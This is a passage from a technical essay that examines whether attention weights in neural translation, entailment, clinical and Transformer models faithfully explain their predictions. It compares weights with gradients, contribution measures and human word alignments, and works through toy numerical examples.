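- In the "soft" version, which uses a weighted average as in translation, the model multiplies the whole average by another number between 0 and 1. The weights sum to 1 for every word, but if this number is close to 0, even the brightest patch contributes very little. A map of the weights alone doesn't show that.
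- Training also included a penalty that pushed the total weight on each location, summed over the caption, toward 1. Xu and colleagues found that this improved BLEU, but it means that a location may receive weight partly because it had received too little before.

Attention then spread to tasks where the output isn't a sequence of words at all. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, trained models to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. One recurrent network processed the premise. A second started from the first one's final memory and processed the hypothesis. The model then formed a weighted average r of the premise vectors and combined it with the second network's last output, h_N:

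h* = tanh(W_p r + W_x h_N)

The model chose one of the three answers from h*, which depends partly on h_N. Because h_N already carries information from both sentences, the premise can affect the answer without going through the attention weights.

Just before presenting their heatmaps, Rocktäschel and colleagues warned that the weights must be interpreted with care because the model does not have to rely on attention alone. The warning seems justified, since a model without attention got 80.9% of the answers right, compared with 82.3% with attention and 83.5% with a version that computed new weights for every word of the hypothesis. The model could evidently get most of what the task needed without attention.

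In the abstract of the same paper, Rocktäschel and colleagues make the stronger claim that their analysis of the weights demonstrates the model's ability to reason about pairs of words and phrases. Their evidence was a set of examples hand-picked from ten random samples for each model. In one, the two sentences conflicted over whether a coat was pink or blue, and the model put weight on *pink* but not on *yellow*, the color of a toy. The researchers took this as a sign of contextual understanding. It may have been, but a model that reached its answer mainly through h_N could have produced the same weights.

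By 2016, the reading of attention as explanation had become a general claim about the method. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, described attention as an important way to explain how neural models work.

### From "built to align" to "explains"

People who read attention weights as explanations seldom spell out their argument. Roughly, they reason that attention was designed to find the relevant parts of the input and the heatmaps highlight parts that look relevant, so the weights show which parts led to the output.

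The large gain in BLEU shows that the translation model used its context vectors. But training favored any attention weights that improved the predictions, whether or not they matched the designers' idea of relevance. And if the useful information in the annotation of *the* came from *man*, the attention plot would still show the bright square at *the*.

The argument is also weaker outside translation. Bilingual readers largely agree on which English words correspond to a French word, so they can at least recognize an absurd heatmap. There is no comparable agreement about which input words correspond to a single answer such as "contradiction" or a medical prediction, so readers can only judge whether the highlighted words seem like good reasons.

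In *RETAIN*, an early paper on using attention for explanation, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) concluded that the standard design was unsuitable. They wanted to predict heart failure from patients' records in a form that doctors could interpret. In their view, the recurrent encoder "hinders interpretation" because it mixes information from different visits before attention weighs them. RETAIN instead represents each visit by a plain sum of learned vectors, one for each diagnosis, drug or procedure code recorded that day, and uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights.

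Even so, Choi and colleagues did not think that a weight for each visit was enough. It would reveal which visit was influential "but not why". They therefore added a second set of weights, β_j, with one number for each entry of visit j's vector. Because everything after the weights is a sum, the model's score for heart failure splits into one contribution per code:

contribution of code k at visit j = α_j × W(β_j ∘ v_k)

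Here α_j is the weight of the visit, v_k is the vector for the code, and W turns the result into a score. Suppose a visit has the highest weight, 0.6, and contains two codes for which the second factor is 2 and −2. Their contributions, 1.2 and −1.2, cancel out. The visit with the most attention then has no net effect on the score, which a heatmap of the visit weights would not show.

This had almost no effect on accuracy. Choi and colleagues measured the probability that a model ranks a random patient who developed heart failure above a random one who did not. This probability was 0.871 for both RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network, and 0.862 for a recurrent network with standard attention.

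The breakdown treats the weights as fixed, but they depend on the whole record. Removing a code would also change the weights of other codes, so a code's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to one patient's record, the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit fell, although those codes had not changed.

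Choi and colleagues evaluated interpretability only on that patient. Old skin problems contributed little to the prediction and recent heart problems a lot, "as expected". Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%, so the model was clearly sensitive to timing. Adding the drugs to the original record lowered the risk from 24.7% to 21.7%, from which they inferred that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk. But this only shows how the model's prediction responds to a drug code, and the prediction can fall even if the drug has no effect on the heart.

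## What the equations let an attention weight explain

In the 2014 model, the attention weight α_ij is by definition the number by which the decoder multiplies annotation j when it forms the context vector c_i. A heatmap labels each weight with a source word and an output word, and readers usually want to know whether the source word led to the output word. The equations alone show much of how an annotation's weight differs from a word's influence on the output.

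### Words reach the context vector by many routes

Let x_k be the vector for source word k. A slight change in x_k alters the annotations, and it also alters the scores and therefore the weights. Differentiating the weighted sum gives a term for each effect, with Σ_j adding over all source positions:

∂c_i/∂x_k = Σ_j α_ij ∂h_j/∂x_k + Σ_j α_ij (h_j − c_i) ∂e_ij/∂x_k

The left-hand sum is the effect of word k on c_i through the annotations. Every annotation depends on the whole sentence, so word k affects c_i through all of them, but α_ik weights only one. The right-hand sum is the effect through the weights. Changing word k can raise some scores and lower others, which moves c_i toward some annotations and away from others. The scores depend on word k through both h_j and the decoder's previous state, which already contains information about the source.

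Reading α_ik as the influence of word k keeps only the j = k part of the left-hand sum. This would be correct if each annotation depended only on its own word and the weights did not depend on the input. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the annotation of *the* is 30% *the* and 70% *man*, while the annotation of *man* is 10% *the* and 90% *man*. If the weights are 0.9 on *the* and 0.1 on *man*, then *the* has a share of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28 in the context vector and *man* has 0.72, although the bright square is at *the*.

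Transformer encoders also mix information between positions. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues criticized studies that describe attention as linking words, because it links vectors that each blend several words. They used gradients to estimate the blend in BERT, an early Transformer language model. The original word's share shrank from layer to layer, but that word usually remained the largest single contributor. Labeling a position in BERT with its word is therefore a simplification, but it has some basis.

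The derivative is simpler without any mixing. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyzed a text classifier with a single attention layer, in which each value vector depends only on its own token (a word or piece of a word) and its position. For one head, the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the vector of token t is

α_t W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ + (α_t / √d) · W_ℓ(v_t − v̄) · W_kᵀ q

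Here v_t is the token's value vector, v̄ is the weighted average of all the value vectors, W_ℓ is the final layer, q is the query, and W_v and W_k produce the values and keys. Both terms contain α_t, so a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient. Lopardo and colleagues think this partly explains why attention weights and gradients correlate, but they caution that this explanation may not hold in deeper models. The general formula supports that caution, because a word with α_ik close to zero can still have a large effect through its neighbors' annotations.

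Even in this favorable case, the weight α_t does not show whether the vector it multiplies raises or lowers the score, because α_t is always positive. In one text given to a sentiment classifier, *popular* was the most important word by both the average and the maximum of the heads' weights, but not by any of the gradient or word-removal methods.

Recent evidence on how much the omitted terms matter in practice comes from language models. These have no separate encoder, and each position attends to the text up to that point. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, averaged a small model's attention to each token over all heads and output positions. They compared this average with the derivative of the outputs with respect to that token, which covers every route through the network. Across 85 documents, the average rank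 correlation was 0.534, and it rose to 0.635 when they multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applied to.

So tokens that receive a lot of attention overall tend to be influential overall. This is weaker evidence that a single weight in one head's heatmap reflects influence, because averaging can hide large errors in individual weights. The overall match may also reflect the text more than the model. Maiorca and colleagues found that two kinds of language model without attention, Mamba and RWKV-4, had influence patterns that matched the averaged attention of other models about as well as a Transformer's did. They also proved that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same predictions must have similar derivatives. A token that any good model must rely on will therefore be influential in many models, whatever their mechanisms.

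### A large weight can have a small effect

The decoder adds up the products α_ij h_j, so the effect of a weight depends on the annotation h_j it multiplies. The 2014 equations keep every entry of an annotation between −1 and 1, so its length can be anything from 0 to about 45. A weight of 0.6 on an annotation of length 5 adds a vector of length 3, while a weight of 0.2 on an annotation of length 30 adds one of length 6.

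Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product. In a Transformer head, the weight applies to a transformed vector f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O, where W_V and b_V produce the value and W_O is the head's part of the layer's output matrix. Their measure is the length of the weighted vector:

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

In BERT, the separator that marks the end of a passage had very large weights but short vectors, and the heads that gave it more weight tended to have shorter vectors for it. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Frequent words also had shorter vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between length and a word's frequency rank, while the weights showed almost no relation to frequency. BERT had learned to play down common words through shorter vectors,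 which a heatmap of weights does not show.

Length isn't the whole story either, because vectors can point in different directions and cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the sum. For a context vector c_i, the contribution of annotation j is

(c_i · α_ij h_j) / ‖c_i‖² = α_ij × (‖h_j‖ / ‖c_i‖) × cos(c_i, h_j)

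The cosine is 1 if the annotation points the same way as the context vector, 0 if it is perpendicular, and negative if it points against it. The contributions always add up to 1, but individual ones can be negative. The toy example from earlier, with the weights for its first output word, gives the following:

| Position | Annotation | Weight | Weight × length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
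| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.74 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.12 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.090 | 0.127 | 0.14 |

Position 3 has little more than a third of position 2's weight but contributes slightly more to the context vector (0.755, 0.335), because its annotation is longer and closer to that vector in direction.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by each measure, set the transformed vectors of the top or bottom tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Contribution weights picked out the important tokens best and raw attention weights worst, with the length-corrected versions in between. They excluded tokens known as attention sinks from this comparison because removing them would have penalized the attention-based measures.

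An attention sink is a token, often the first in a text, that receives a lot of attention but carries little relevant information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks by this mismatch and reports it across several architectures. In five open models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector typically had between 5% and 30% of the usual length. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one group of models that process both images and text, where sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length.

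The weight on a sink can still affect the context vector. The weights must sum to 1, so a sink with a weight of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for everything else. If the sink's vector is close to zero, the context vector shrinks. The derivative shows the same effect. For an annotation of zero, h_j − c_i is −c_i, so raising its score pulls the context vector toward zero. A large weight on a sink can therefore indicate that the head is contributing little at that step. Cunningham and Muça Cirone go further and argue that the sinks in their models actively suppress information, because their vectors point against those of other tokens.

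All these measures stop at the context vector, and the output layer may not use everything in it. In the 2014 model, the matrix C_o turns the 2,000 entries of c_i into 1,000 numbers. If the model predicts each word before updating its state, as the paper's appendix describes, at least 1,000 independent directions in c_i have no immediate effect on the predicted word, though they can still affect later words through the state update. An annotation could contribute a lot to c_i in these directions without affecting the word printed beside it in the heatmap.

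Lopardo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in output. For their classifier and long texts, LIME's value for a word is approximately proportional to

W_ℓ(α_t v_t − α′_t v′_t)

averaged over the heads, where α′_t and v′_t belong to the "unknown word" marker that replaces the removed word. If the final layer maps v_t to zero, the weight α_t drops out of the formula, however large it is. Their proof requires that all the words differ, but the approximation also worked reasonably well on real reviews with repeated words.

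### The previous word, the decoder state and rival words

A translation model chooses one word over others, so a full explanation has to involve the alternatives. The 2014 output layer allows an exact breakdown if we hold fixed which entry it keeps from each neighboring pair. The difference between the scores of two candidate words a and b is then

score(a) − score(b) = r_ab · U_o s_(i−1) + r_ab · V_o E y_(i−1) + Σ_j α_ij (r_ab · C_o h_j)

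where r_ab is a vector that depends on the two candidates. The three parts come from the decoder's previous state, the previous output word and the context vector.

Attention weights appear only in the last part, the context term. They set how much each source position contributes to the context vector, and they sum to 1 even when that vector hardly affects the choice of word. In French, *parce* is almost always followed by *que*. A decoder that has just produced *parce* could predict *que* from that word alone, and the heatmap would still contain a full row of weights for *que*. The state term reflects the source sentence as well as the French output, because the state carries source information from the encoder and from earlier context vectors.

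The weights in the formula also don't depend on a and b. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) makes this a general objection to reading attention as alignment. If two possible translations diverge at some step and the two candidate words correspond to different source words, the explanation should change with the candidate. But the model computes its attention weights before it chooses the word, so both candidates get the same weights. The problem arises in ordinary use because beam search can select a word that was not the most probable at its step.

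The toy example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the products r_ab · C_o h_j and r_ac · C_o h_j have the values in the table, where a is the current word and b and c are two rivals.

| Position | Weight | Value for a over b | Contribution | Value for a over c | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.245 | −1 | −0.245 | 3 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 |

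Position 1 has two-thirds of the weight. It contributes 1.33 to the preference for a over b, which is more than the context vector's total of 1.175, because position 2 favors b. But position 1 contributes nothing to the preference for a over c, which comes mostly from position 2, so a single row of weights cannot represent the contributions to both preferences.

Unlike attention weights, gradients depend on the candidate word, because each output word has its own parameters in the final layer. This is why Ding and colleagues recommended them. Attention weights still describe which annotations the decoder drew on before choosing a word, but they are the same whichever word it then chooses.

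### Could other weights have given the same output?

If very different weights would have produced the same result, it is harder to claim that these particular weights explain it. Suppose each weight α_ij changes by an amount δ_j. The context vector stays the same only if

δ_1 + … + δ_T = 0 and δ_1 h_1 + … + δ_T h_T = 0

and no weight may become negative. For a 30-word sentence in the 2014 model, these are 2,001 equations (one for the sum and one for each entry of an annotation) in 30 unknowns. Unless the annotations happen to be related in a special way, the only solution is no change at all. The context vector therefore determines the weights. Another solution becomes certain only when the input has more than 2,001 words.

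If two annotations are almost identical, moving a weight of 0.4 from one to the other changes c_i by only 0.4 times the small difference between them. The two heatmaps would look quite different, but the decoder would receive almost the same vector.

With small vectors, it is easy to find different attention weights that give exactly the same context vector. For example, suppose four positions have annotations (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The last two positions together have 40% of the weight in the first case and none in the second.

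Brunner and colleagues proved the general result for Transformer heads. In the version of BERT they studied, a head's value vectors have 64 entries, and its input can have 512 tokens. For an input of that length, the weights can change in at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions without affecting the head's output. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. The step can only be as large as the first weight to reach zero allows, so the weights usually can't change much when nearly all the weight is on one token.

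This proof concerns how a head uses its weights, not how it computes them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the size of the key vectors also matters. For given keys, a head can change its weights only by changing its query, which has 64 entries in BERT. Most of the alternative rows of weights would need a combination of scores that no query can produce. Since the output also has 64 entries, a small change in the query will in general change the output. A researcher could therefore insert many of the alternatives that Brunner and colleagues proved to exist by hand, but the head could not compute them from that text.

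Whether such alternatives undermine an explanation depends on what the explanation claims. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) want an explanation to support the claim that the prediction would have been different if the weights had been different. That claim fails as a general statement if different weights can produce the same prediction, but the model may still have used these weights on this occasion. Naim and Asher also point out that the task itself may allow several explanations. For example, any one of several passages in a film review may be enough to identify it as favorable.

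Brunner and colleagues tried to make the weights unique by removing the part that does not affect the output, and called the remainder "effective attention". In BERT, it equaled ordinary attention for inputs short enough that only one set of weights could produce the output, and diverged from it as inputs grew longer. Effective attention lacked ordinary attention's peak on separators in the middle layers. However, effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1.

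Naim and Asher modified the calculation so that the weights do sum to 1. The modified weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher argued that they never are. For example, three positions with values of 1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an output of 0.85. The modified calculation changes the weights to about 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092, which sum to 1 and give the same output.

The original version has a deeper problem. In the same example, it produces weights of 0.425, 0 and −0.425, so positions 1 and 3 each account for half the output, although position 1 actually contributed 0.9 and position 3 contributed −0.05. Effective attention is unique because it depends only on the output and the value vectors. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish between different ways the head might have produced that output.

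The weights are even less likely to be unique when the output is a single number, as in a classifier that chooses between two answers. Suppose three positions have values of 3, 1 and −1. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.6, and weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 give 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. The output is the same, but the word with the highest weight in the heatmap changes from the first to the second. Only two equations constrain the weights here, so with three or more words, different weights can normally produce the same score, however large the annotations are. Even more sets of weights produce the same answer if the score can change, because it only has to stay on the same side of the threshold. Experiments that alter the weights therefore work under very different conditions in classification than in translation.

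All of this concerns one input at a time, but a model must use the same parameters for every input, which removes much of the freedom. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) proved that, for networks made only of single-head attention layers, the outputs across all inputs almost always determine the score matrices, once these are expressed in terms of the original input. The outputs therefore also determine the attention weights on each input. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that, in a layer with several heads, heads with different score matrices cannot cancel each other out on every input, even if the output is a single number.

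These results make it harder to dismiss attention weights as arbitrary, but they are difficult to apply. Konda shows that the effect of deeper layers can be extremely faint. Near an input of zero, the last layer's scores first appear in the third-order derivatives of a softmax network with one layer, the seventh-order derivatives with two layers, and the 55th-order derivatives with four. The proof also omits the feed-forward layers and residual connections of real Transformers. Even a weight that one could in principle recover from a model's behavior may multiply a vector that barely affects the output.

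### Averaging annotations and averaging predictions

The last gap appears when we read α_ij as the probability that source word j produced output word i. Let g(h) be the probability of the output word given an annotation h, with the decoder's other inputs held fixed. A model in which the alignment is a true hidden variable computes Σ_j α_ij g(h_j), whereas attention computes g(Σ_j α_ij h_j). In the earlier example, the two values were 0.67 and 0.39, respectively.

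The difference matters for explanation because only the hidden-variable model comes with a natural way of dividing up the credit. Each position supplies α_ij g(h_j) of the word's probability, and these amounts add up to the total. Dividing by the total gives the probability of each alignment after the word is known. For the same example, where the word has a probability of 0.88 at positions 1 and 3 and almost zero at position 2, the results are:

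| Position | Weight before the choice | If the model produces the word | If it produces some other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

These probabilities change with the chosen word, which answers Ding and colleagues' objection. An attention model never computes a separate prediction for each position, so it lacks the quantities needed to calculate them. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) describes a model that has a true hidden alignment and separates the probability of aligning two words from the probability of translating one as the other.

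Deng and colleagues proved that if the prediction, as a function of the weights, never curves by more than some amount c, the probabilities from the two calculations differ by at most c. The bound is reassuring only when c is small, since any two probabilities differ by at most 1.

Their experiments, on recurrent models that are now obsolete, suggest that attention learns something close to a hidden alignment. On a German-English dataset, training with exact averaging of the predictions raised BLEU from 32.77 to 33.29 and produced more concentrated weights. Stronger evidence came from a model trained with ordinary attention, which performed only slightly worse when they made it average the predictions from its five highest-weighted positions instead. A model trained with hidden alignment performed badly when tested with ordinary attention.

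Deng and colleagues also trained a second network to estimate the alignment from the source sentence and the complete translation. In one example, this corrected the links for *actually* and *violent*, which depended on the words that came next. Shankar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, built a similar correction into the decoder. After producing each word, the decoder uses it to update the alignment and passes the result to the next step. On five translation tasks, they reported better translations and more accurate alignments than existing attention models produced.

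Neither approach extends easily to the Transformer. It has 48 sets of cross-attention weights per output word, one for each head, so a hidden-variable model would have to consider every combination of one source position per head. For a 20-word source sentence, that is 20⁴⁸ combinations for each word of the translation.

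## Attention weights compared with word alignments

The title of the 2014 paper describes a model that learns to align as well as translate. Bahdanau and colleagues measured its translations with BLEU, but their evidence for the alignments was a handful of heatmaps. Cho also relied on inspection in the lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), which treat the weights as an alignment matrix. Cho thought it "quite clear, especially to a French-English bilingual speaker" that the model had captured how words and phrases in the two languages correspond. From 2015 onward, researchers tested this by comparing the weights with word links from human annotators and older alignment programs.

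### Alignment error rate

The usual measure is the alignment error rate (AER), which compares a set of proposed links, A, with links that people drew by hand. Annotators label a link *sure* if it is clear and *possible* if it is debatable. If S contains the sure links and P contains all the links, sure and possible, then

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the vertical bars count links. AER is 0 when A includes every sure link and nothing outside P, and 1 when A has no links in common with P.

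An attention model produces weights instead of links, so researchers usually link each output word to the source word with the largest weight. Suppose a model translates *the man has slept* as *l'homme a dormi* with these made-up weights:

| French word | the | man | has | slept | Resulting link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l' | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.02 | man |
| homme | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | man |
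| a | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.50 | slept |
| dormi | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.80 | slept |

The annotators marked *the*–*l'*, *man*–*homme*, *has*–*a* and *slept*–*dormi* as sure, and *man*–*l'* as possible. Two of the four proposed links are sure and three are in P, so AER = 1 − (2 + 3) / (4 + 4) = 0.375. Moving 0.06 of the weight in the third row from *slept* to *has* would correct the one wrong link and cut AER to 0.125, although the context vector would hardly change. Raising the largest weight for *homme* from 0.90 to 0.99 would not change AER.

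Taking the largest weight also gives every output word exactly one link. A word with two counterparts in the source can be linked to only one of them, and a word with no counterpart gets a wrong link whatever its weights are. Some of the measured error therefore comes from converting the weights into links.

The annotators aligned a particular human translation, but the model would usually produce a different one. Li describes forced decoding as the typical way around this. At each step, researchers feed the decoder the next word of the human translation, regardless of which word the model would have chosen. The resulting attention weights may therefore be for words to which the model assigned low probability.

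### How closely the weights matched

Luong and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure the alignments as a whole. They used forced decoding on 508 English-German sentence pairs with hand-made word alignments from RWTH Aachen University.

| Method | AER |
|---|---|
| Global attention | 0.39 |
| Local attention, predicted center | 0.36 |
| Local attention, fixed center | 0.34 |
| Several models combined | 0.34 |
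| Berkeley Aligner (statistical) | 0.32 |

The attention models came close to the Berkeley Aligner, even though the aligner could link a word to several others. But the global model in this test computed its scores from the decoder state alone, without comparing that state with the encoder's vectors, so its AER of 0.39 does not fairly represent global attention in general. The local models gave weight only to source words within 10 positions of a center. In the model with the best AER, the center for output word i was source position i. That is a decent guess for English and German, so the window may partly explain the AER of 0.34.

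Models with better alignment did not reliably translate better. The local model that predicted its center had a slightly worse AER than the one with a fixed center, but its BLEU score was slightly higher, at 19.0 against 18.6. Combining eight models improved translation considerably, but AER did not fall below 0.34.

The weights were useful for words outside the model's vocabulary. Luong and colleagues used them to match each "unknown" marker in a translation to a source word, then replaced the marker with a translation or copy of that word. This raised the BLEU score by 1.9 points for the best local model and 1.2 points for the global model in the table. The gains are good evidence that the largest weight often falls on the right source word, since a wrong word would rarely have helped.

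Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with fast-align, a statistical aligner, in six translation directions. They let recurrent models built with Nematus translate freely, then ran fast-align on each source sentence and the model's own output. Their match score is the share of output words for which the most attended source word is also the one fast-align linked to that output word. They also computed the share of total attention weight that fell on fast-align's links.

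| Direction | Match | Weight on fast-align's links |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |

Five of these results are better than they look, because fast-align makes many mistakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) later measured its AER on German-English at 0.257 in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*. Even weights that agreed perfectly with human annotators would have differed from fast-align in many places. However, Koehn and Knowles left out any output word that fast-align did not link, which removed some of the harder cases.

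The German-to-English result needs a different explanation. In Koehn and Knowles's heatmap, all the bright squares seemed to be one position away from fast-align's links, yet the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive reason for this. They had also seen equally large differences with other training data, so the mismatch was probably not a fluke of one model.

### The one-position shift

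*A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) had already reported this shift. It found that the attention peaks of some models were consistently one token off, and gave examples from English-German and English-French. Their convolutional encoders combine the vectors of neighboring words instead of processing the sentence one word at a time. So the shift was not limited to one language pair or to recurrent encoders.

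Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation for why attention weights in Transformers can differ from word alignments. When a decoder is about to produce word i, the last word it has received is word i−1, so its internal vector may represent word i−1 better than word i, which it has not yet chosen. In that case, the attention weights will tend to fall on the source word that corresponds to word i−1, and a heatmap that labels this row with word i will look one position off.

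To test the premise, Chen and colleagues trained small networks to recover words from the decoder's vectors. Their accuracy was above 98% in every layer for the word the decoder had just received, but no higher than 83.5% in any layer for the word it was about to produce.

The remedy is to wait one step. Chen and colleagues linked word i using the weights from step i+1, when word i is the decoder's input. For German to English, this cut AER from 0.333 to 0.209. They also trained models in the opposite direction and merged the two sets of links, which gave the following results:

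| Language pair | AER, weights from step i | AER, weights from step i+1 | AER, GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 0.281 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| French-English | 0.160 | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| Romanian-English | 0.309 | 0.239 | 0.260 |
| Chinese-English | 0.289 | 0.202 | 0.185 |

Ding and colleagues had argued a year earlier that attention weights alone were insufficient for clean alignments. The table shows that they can be sufficient in a Transformer, but only with the right step and layer. For German to English, the shifted reading gave an AER of 0.209 in layer 3, 0.557 in layer 4 and 0.815 in layer 6. Layer 5 was best at aligning the next word. Chen and colleagues could choose a good layer without human-annotated links by finding the layers where the alignments from the two translation directions agreed most.

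Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern independently. When their German-to-English Transformer had just received *a* and was about to produce *student*, its early layers gave the most weight to *ein* and its later layers to *Schüler*. AER was 0.477 when they assigned the weights to the upcoming word and 0.298 for the word just received, using the best layer in each case. Replacing the weights with the lengths of the weighted vectors reduced these figures to 0.414 and 0.250. One reason was that the end-of-sentence marker often had a large weight but a short vector.

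They also found that alignment could depend on the random starting point of training. They trained the model five times from different starting points and, each time, examined the head with the longest weighted vectors. When they assigned that head's links to the word just received, the AER was between 0.236 and 0.257 in four runs and 0.775 in the fifth.

Timing probably also accounts for part of what Koehn and Knowles saw. Recurrent decoders also compute their weights before choosing the next word, and Luong and colleagues had already assigned the weights of their dot-product models to the word the decoder had just received. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Koehn and Knowles found no such shift in the other five directions. A decoder can probably learn either pattern. Annotations also carry information about neighboring words, so a model that attends one position away can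 still get what it needs, which would explain why the translations did not suffer. Koehn and Knowles did not test this.

The shifted reading produces better alignments, but it can't explain the model's choice of word i, because the weights from step i+1 don't exist until the model has chosen that word. They influence word i+1 instead. *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding* (2022) points out that because the links arrive a step late, they are awkward to use for making a model include required words as it translates. Labeling each row of such a heatmap with the word the decoder has just received is better for showing alignment, but the row to use for studying what went into a word is the one from the step that produced it, even if the result looks worse.

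Large language models usually process the German and English tokens as a single sequence. *Salute the Classic* (2024) examined Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, after further training on German-to-English translation. The test sentence was *Heute gehe ich in den Park* ("Today, I'm going to the park"). With attention averaged over all 32 layers, the attention weights for the English tokens all tended to concentrate on the same German token, *in*. The paper concludes that extracting alignments from these weights is not feasible.

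One sentence and one way of averaging don't support so strong a conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' Transformer, averaging the shifted weights over all layers raised AER from 0.209 to 0.547, although layer 3 alone aligned words well. Some layers or heads of Llama 2 may also align words well. The example still shows that an average over all layers can be a very poor guide to which words correspond.

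### Errors or useful context?

The shift is best seen as a labeling problem, since the model may be working well while the reader attaches its weights to the wrong word. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, studied cases where the weight instead spreads over several source words, and asked whether the attention mechanism was making errors or the model needed those other words.

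They trained two recurrent German-to-English models and tested them on the same 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs that Luong and colleagues had used for English-to-German translation. One model had input feeding, which gives the decoder information about its earlier attention.

| System | AER | BLEU on the same sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Attention without input feeding | 0.60 | 23.85 |
| Attention with input feeding | 0.37 | 27.18 |
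| GIZA++ | 0.31 | – |

The model with better alignments also translated better here. This partly supports treating departures from alignment as errors, but input feeding could have improved translation and alignment separately. Comparing the figures with those from other studies is also risky, because GIZA++ has an AER of 0.31 in this test and 0.178 in Chen and colleagues' test, on the same 508 sentence pairs.

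Ghader and Monz broke the results down by part of speech for the model with input feeding. To use the whole row of weights and not just the largest, they computed an "attention loss". For an output word that human annotators linked to one source word, this is the negative logarithm of the weight on that source word. With natural logarithms, a weight of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.69. If an output word has several links, the target is an equal split of the weight between them.

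The average attention loss for verbs was almost twice that for nouns. Verbs did not have many more links, with 1.2 source words each on average compared with 1.1 for nouns. The weight itself was more spread out:

| Part of speech of the output word | Share of weight on linked source words |
|---|---|
| Numerals | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Adjectives | 66% |
| Verbs | 49% |
| Pronouns | 45% |
| Particles | 36% |
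| All words | 54% |

Yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns, giving the correct word a higher probability on average. A higher attention loss tended to go with a worse prediction for nouns, but this relationship was weak for verbs.

For verbs, the attention weight outside the human alignment links went to adverbs and negation (16%), punctuation (14%), and auxiliary verbs, objects and subjects (9% each). Ghader and Monz concluded that attention to words other than the linked one is necessary for translating verbs. Koehn and Knowles had argued similarly, but without measurements, that a model may also attend to a verb's subject and object because they can help determine its translation.

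This is plausible, but the data don't show that the extra attention is necessary. Nouns may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to attention. For example, the models' vocabularies included only the 30,000 most common words in each language, and names and technical terms are mostly nouns. The weak correlation for verbs shows that attention outside the alignment links did little visible harm, which would also be true if the extra attention were irrelevant.

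The list of attended words is hard to interpret too. Ghader and Monz did not compare the 9% for subjects with how common subjects are in the sentences, so it is unclear whether the model favored them. A partial one-position shift could also produce some of this pattern, because the words next to a verb are often its subject, auxiliary or adverb. Koehn and Knowles had found a shift in the same translation direction, German to English, but Ghader and Monz did not check for one. Their AER of 0.37 makes a complete shift unlikely in the model with input feeding, but does not rule out a partial one.

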